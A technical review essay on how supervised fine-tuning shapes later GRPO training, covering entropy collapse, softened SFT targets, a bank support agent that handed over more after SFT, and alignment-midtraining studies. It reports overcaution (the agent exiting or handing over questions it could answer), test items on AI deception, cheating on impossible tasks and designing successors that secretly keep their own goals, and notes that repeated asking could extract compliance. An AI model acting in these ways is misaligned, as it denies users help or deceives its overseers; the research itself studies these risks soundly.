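The usual rule is to start GRPO from the checkpoint that already solves the most problems. For Qwen, that was the checkpoint with the most SFT, and it was the worst starting point. Its best pass@10 during GRPO was 48.1%, compared with 80.6% for the checkpoint with the least SFT. DeepSeek's results hardly depended on the length of SFT.

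A choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.227 when one token gets 94% of the probability, and 0.120 when it gets about 97%. Across Qwen's 15 runs, higher entropy before GRPO went with a better result (a rank correlation of +0.69). Accuracy before GRPO predicted the result just as well, but higher accuracy went with a worse result (−0.75), the opposite of what developers assume. SFT length tracked the average results more closely than entropy did, with longer SFT always going with a worse average. The 3.8-epoch checkpoint did worse than those at 1.9 and 2.9 epochs even though its entropy was higher.

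Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to uniform groups. In one GRPO run, the 5.8-epoch model's success rate on single attempts fell to 2%, and at that rate 85% of groups of eight contain only failures. This can explain why the model recovered so little, but not why its success rate fell. At its initial rate of 18.7%, only about 19% of groups would have been uniform if the problems were equally hard. DeepSeek never came near this range, since it succeeded on at least 35% of single attempts from the start. Its entropy also halved during SFT, so a large fall in entropy does not by itself ruin a starting policy.

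The size of the effect is uncertain because two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. The pass@10 figures above come from tests during training, with 20 attempts per problem on 40 problems. In a more thorough evaluation with 128 attempts, Qwen's pass@10 after GRPO was 59.7% for the shortest SFT, 64.3% for 1.9 epochs and 55.3% for the longest. The longest SFT still did worst, but it trailed the best checkpoint by 9 points instead of 32. In this evaluation, GRPO lowered Qwen's pass@10 at every length of SFT.

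Two attempts to repair the 5.8-epoch checkpoint failed, each in a single run. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 lowered its best pass@10 from 52.7% to 46.1%, and it hurt the 1-epoch checkpoint even more. Label smoothing, which changes the SFT target to give every token in the vocabulary a little probability, raised the share of single attempts solved before GRPO to 60%. However, pass@10 during GRPO never exceeded 21.4%. Aphale and Liu did not test an entropy bonus, which might still repair a collapsed checkpoint during GRPO.

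Larger studies also give reason not to choose a checkpoint by its score. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) covers hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained with SFT and then GRPO on mathematics. In some cases, a model with better SFT scores ended up substantially worse than one that had skipped SFT. Loss on held-out examples and success rate over many attempts were better predictors of final performance. Success rate over many attempts would not have helped much in choosing among Qwen's code checkpoints, each of which solved 90–93% of problems at least once in 64 attempts.

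For refusals, the equivalent mistake would be to choose the SFT checkpoint that refuses the most harmful prompts and answers the most harmless ones under greedy decoding. Such a checkpoint might assign nearly all the probability to its remaining mistakes, so GRPO would get groups containing only refusals on the harmless prompts it still refuses. Entropy may be more useful here than it was for code, because Aphale and Liu measured it on the first token of the answer. That token often determines whether a model refuses, but its entropy is a poor measure of how varied a program will be. Low entropy only shows that the probability is concentrated on few first tokens, so a developer also has to check whether those tokens lead to refusing or complying.

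### Supervised targets that keep other answers possible

Stopping SFT earlier is the simplest remedy. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, found that a model can drift too far from its base model's distribution, which they call distributional forgetting, before it shows the usual signs of overfitting. In their mathematics experiments, the checkpoints with the most varied answers gave the best results after reinforcement learning. They measured variety by entropy and by how much the model's answers overlap in wording. Their method, Adaptive Early-Stop Loss, did better than choosing a single stopping point for the whole run. It adjusts the training on individual tokens and short sequences to balance learning new patterns against preserving the base model's distribution.

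Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, change the target of SFT. Ordinary SFT pushes the demonstrated token towards a probability of 1 and every other token towards zero. GIFT, short for Gibbs Initialization with Finite Temperature, has this target for each token y:

π_target(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(b · 1[y = y*])

Here y* is the demonstrated token, and 1[y = y*] equals 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The strength b is adjustable (the paper calls it β, but it has the opposite effect to the KL penalty's β). The target is again the reward-tilted reference, with the base model as the reference and a reward of 1 for matching the demonstration. The demonstrated token gains probability, and all the others keep their odds relative to one another. As b grows without limit, the target approaches that of ordinary SFT.

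Suppose the base model gives a 1% probability to the token that begins a helpful answer, and the demonstration contains that token. With b = 5, the target is 60%. If the base model gave the token 50%, the target would be 99.3%. Ordinary SFT would aim for 100% in both cases.

The form of the target also fits the KL-penalised objective that often follows, because tilts add up as they do across reference resets. A tilt of b in the supervised stage followed by a tilt of c in reinforcement learning amounts to a single tilt of b + c, provided the first stage hasn't reduced an answer's probability to zero. This assumes that both stages reward the same thing, which is only roughly true. The supervised stage rewards agreement with one particular solution, while reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer.

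Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 mathematics solutions, then applied GRPO on 10,000 other problems. On six tests of mathematics and code, Qwen averaged 59.6% after GIFT and GRPO, compared with 55.1% after ordinary SFT and GRPO. Llama averaged 39.1% with GIFT and 34.1% with ordinary SFT. Before GRPO, ordinary SFT scored slightly higher than GIFT on Qwen's single attempts, but GIFT gained more from additional attempts. Label smoothing made results worse here too. It adds the same probability to sensible alternatives and to nonsense, whereas GIFT follows the base model's relative probabilities for the alternatives.

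Some of GIFT's advantage may come from a weak baseline. The supervised stage lasted six epochs, about as long as the SFT that did the most damage in Aphale and Liu's Qwen runs. A comparison with SFT stopped after one or two epochs would show how much the new target adds.

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a third approach, PEAR, which gives more weight to the demonstration steps that the model is likely to repeat when it solves problems by itself. PEAR led to stronger final models on logic puzzles and mathematics. Applied to refusals, this weighting might work against a developer who uses demonstrations to teach something the model almost never does.

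Keeping alternatives possible also creates a safety risk. If a base model refuses a harmful request half the time and the demonstrations show a refusal, GIFT with b = 5 still trains the model towards complying about once in 150 answers. Ordinary SFT trains it towards never complying, although it doesn't reach that target. GRPO can penalise the compliant answers, but if a developer skips GRPO or leaves such prompts out of it, an attacker could get the released model to comply by asking repeatedly. None of the tests of GIFT measured refusals, so the size of this risk is unknown.

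### A support agent that answered less after SFT

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (November 2026) comes closer to refusal, because its customer-support agent could decline to answer. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to handle questions about a bank's referral programme. For each message, the agent could answer, ask a clarifying question, hand the customer to a human operator, or exit to the general support system. Handing over or exiting is a form of caution when the agent could have answered.

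The researchers ran GRPO with the same reward starting from both the off-the-shelf model and a version that had first gone through SFT on 8,178 example conversations written by the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They tested all the models on 500 conversations that the company's older bot had passed to human operators. Another model judged whether each answer contained false or unsupported statements or broke the rules for responses, and whether each outcome met the customer's need.

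| Model | Answered | Answers flagged as hallucinations | Met the customer's need |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, the teacher | 70.9% | 15.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen, off the shelf | 72.3% | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| SFT, before filtering the examples | 70.5% | 19.5% | 78.3% |
| SFT, after filtering the examples | 60.2% | 13.6% | 80.4% |
| Filtered SFT, then GRPO | 77.0% | 9.4% | 74.2% |
| GRPO only | 88.9% | 8.6% | 71.5% |

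After GRPO with the same reward, the model that had first gone through SFT answered 12 points less often than the one that had not. Stoianov and colleagues suggest that SFT passed on some of the teacher's preferences about how to respond and when to hand over, and that GRPO only partly changed them.

The figures fit the second half of that explanation well. Before GRPO, the model with SFT answered 60.2% of the time and the one without answered 72.3%. GRPO raised both rates by about 17 points, so the 12-point gap remained. The gap grew when measured in odds, because GRPO multiplied the odds of answering by 2.2 for the model with SFT and by 3.1 for the one without.

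There is less evidence that the caution came from the teacher. A model trained on the unfiltered examples answered about as often as the teacher, but so did the off-the-shelf model. The answering rate dropped to 60.2% only after the researchers filtered the examples. Their filter removed conversations in which the teacher's answer contained a hallucination but kept handovers and exits, so a larger share of the remaining examples ended without an answer. Training on the filtered examples raised the share of test conversations in which the model exited from 15.2% to 22.9%, twice the teacher's rate.

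The researchers trained without a KL penalty, so a pull toward the reference model can't explain why the gap persisted. Answering also wasn't rare overall. If the model had answered every prompt 60% of the time, a group of eight responses would almost always have included an answer. But the average may hide prompts on which the model nearly always exited, as averages did in the mathematics experiments. GRPO also ran for only 40 steps, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

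The reward mattered at least as much as the starting policy. When training started from the off-the-shelf model, rewards that combined accuracy with coverage of the operators' answers led to answering rates between 70% and 89%. The final reward strongly favoured answering because it usually gave nothing for handing over or exiting unless the customer had asked for a human or the question required no lookup.

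The model trained only with GRPO answered more often, but the model that went through both stages met the customer's need slightly more often. These tests used only conversations the old bot had failed to handle, and the large difference they showed between SFT and GRPO nearly disappeared in live use. In a nine-day trial with real customers, the SFT agent closed 82.2% of conversations without a human and the GRPO agent closed 84.4%. The trial did not include the model that went through both stages. GRPO more clearly improved accuracy. Reviewers found unsupported claims in 5.0% of the SFT agent's answers and 0.6% of the GRPO agent's.

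### Teaching a model what AI systems do

In alignment midtraining, developers train the model on documents, usually written by another model, that describe how AI systems behave or should behave. These read like articles, stories or textbook chapters rather than conversations with a user. If the model learns from them that AI assistants behave well, it may behave well itself once someone tells it that it is an AI assistant.

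Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained the baseline on ordinary web text and a second model on the same text with most material about AI filtered out. For two more models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems chose the aligned option in one model's documents and the misaligned option in the other's.

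The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. One question was whether the model would design its successor to follow its developers' goals or to preserve its own while appearing to follow theirs. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers based the rest on a textbook and wrote no documents for them.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
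|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, which included safety data. Afterwards, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the baseline chose the misaligned option 34% of the time on the covered situations, and the model with aligned examples chose it 9% of the time. The gap between them narrowed from 36 points to 25 because the baseline improved.

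The model with misaligned examples made more misaligned choices than the baseline before post-training but fewer afterwards, so the starting rate does not reliably predict the result. Tice and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The order of two branches also reversed in the matched-checkpoint experiment, though they had started almost level.

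A developer can get most of the benefit without pretraining a new model. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on a further billion tokens that included aligned documents. Half of the tokens were synthetic. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, so the researchers trained only one of each kind and could not measure how much results vary between runs.

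### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to repeat this with a model about the size of o4-mini. Tomek Korbak and colleagues trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions.

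On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copy trained on aligned documents still scored best of the three, and the copy trained on misaligned documents scored worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three models scored much higher.

The order mostly disappeared in other tests. In seven tests of chat behaviour, including deception and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, the copies trained on aligned and on misaligned documents usually scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one test, the misaligned documents led to better behaviour than the aligned ones. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that give it an incentive to cheat, the averages for the three copies did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning affected scores on these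 tests more than the documents did.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because their results agree on the one test they share. Tice and colleagues asked questions with two options, most of them about situations that the added documents had covered. OpenAI's results suggest that gains on such questions don't carry over to longer conversations and tasks. Tice and colleagues couldn't check whether their own gains would carry over, because their models were too small for realistic tests with tools and long tasks.

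The models' later training also differed. The smaller models never went through reinforcement learning, so the original experiment could not show whether the effect would survive it. OpenAI's finding is more relevant to PPO and GRPO, though it comes from one kind of document and one model of each type.

A difference in the amount of text is harder to assess. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, not far below the 500 million that Tice and colleagues added successfully at the end of pretraining. But OpenAI's documents were probably a much smaller share of all training text. OpenAI has not published the total, but if it was 10 trillion tokens, the documents made up about 0.003% of it, compared with about 0.09% for Tice and colleagues' smaller model. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, safety text in the last pretraining window protected refusals much less, or not at all, once its share fell to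 about 0.01%. OpenAI's researchers also list too little data as a possible reason for their result.

OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. The resulting models were trained only to be helpful, and none of the tests was designed to measure how often they refused harmful requests or harmless ones that look harmful. The experiment therefore shows that a general expectation about AI behaviour can fade during reinforcement learning, but not what would happen to an initial tendency to refuse.

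### How little it takes to override midtraining

Chloe Li and colleagues introduced model spec midtraining in 2026. It trains a model on documents about its intended behaviour, which developers often set out in a specification, or "model spec". In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues write that this can shape how a model generalises from fine-tuning examples that leave the intended motive unclear. They add that in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), similar documents about Claude's constitution improved its behaviour in agent tests unlike its training, and that the improvement could last through reinforcement learning.

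Baines and colleagues built an invented world to find out when such effects hold. In it, a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter, which shares out work by rules that don't involve cost, or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They trained another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. After general instruction tuning, they trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples of assignments, in which the charter and the lowest price always led to the same choice.

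When the researchers tested cases where the two motives disagreed, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The midtraining decided the outcome because the fine-tuning examples did not favor either motive. It used fewer tokens than OpenAI had, in a far larger model than Tice and colleagues'. A small share of the training text can therefore be enough to determine which motive a model follows when later training does not favor one.

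However, the effect was fragile. When 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the first copy's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. The same number of examples favouring the charter cut the second copy's rate of choosing the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the first copy still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

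Midtraining was also a weak substitute for examples of the behaviour itself. Fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following the charter from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's rate from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those clauses without showing a dispatcher applying them.

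In tests on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, again with assignments on which both motives agreed, GRPO preserved less of the effect than SFT did. After SFT, the model that had read about the charter followed it 34 points more often than a control model. After GRPO without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models preferred the cheapest crew. With written reasoning, the difference was moderate before GRPO and most of it remained afterward. The model that had read about the charter sometimes quoted it in its reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

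In Geodesic's toy model, when two behaviours earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common becomes dominant. That could explain this result if GRPO samples initially reflected the search for a low price more often. Searching for the lowest price is also much easier without room to reason than applying several rules in order, so it may have earned the reward more reliably early in training. Baines and colleagues did not test either explanation, and most of their results come from one run per setting.

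These results suggest that midtraining affects refusals most on requests that later training doesn't cover. If the reward clearly favours answering a type of harmless question, even a few examples may outweigh a lot of midtraining text about caution. If no example or reward distinguishes a careful model from one that refuses anything suspicious, the midtraining text may determine which one the developer gets.

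Sam and colleagues provide some direct evidence on refusals, although their models did not go through reinforcement learning. The models that began training on refusals and rewritten harmful pages earlier in pretraining, and so saw more of them, refused fewer of the ordinary requests in the Alpaca dataset. Simple classifiers also separated safe from harmful text more accurately using those models' internal activations. Learning about harm early may therefore have helped the models recognise harmless requests. However, few Alpaca requests resemble harmful ones, and on prompts that do, the OLMo branch with extra safety text kept more of its mistaken refusals.
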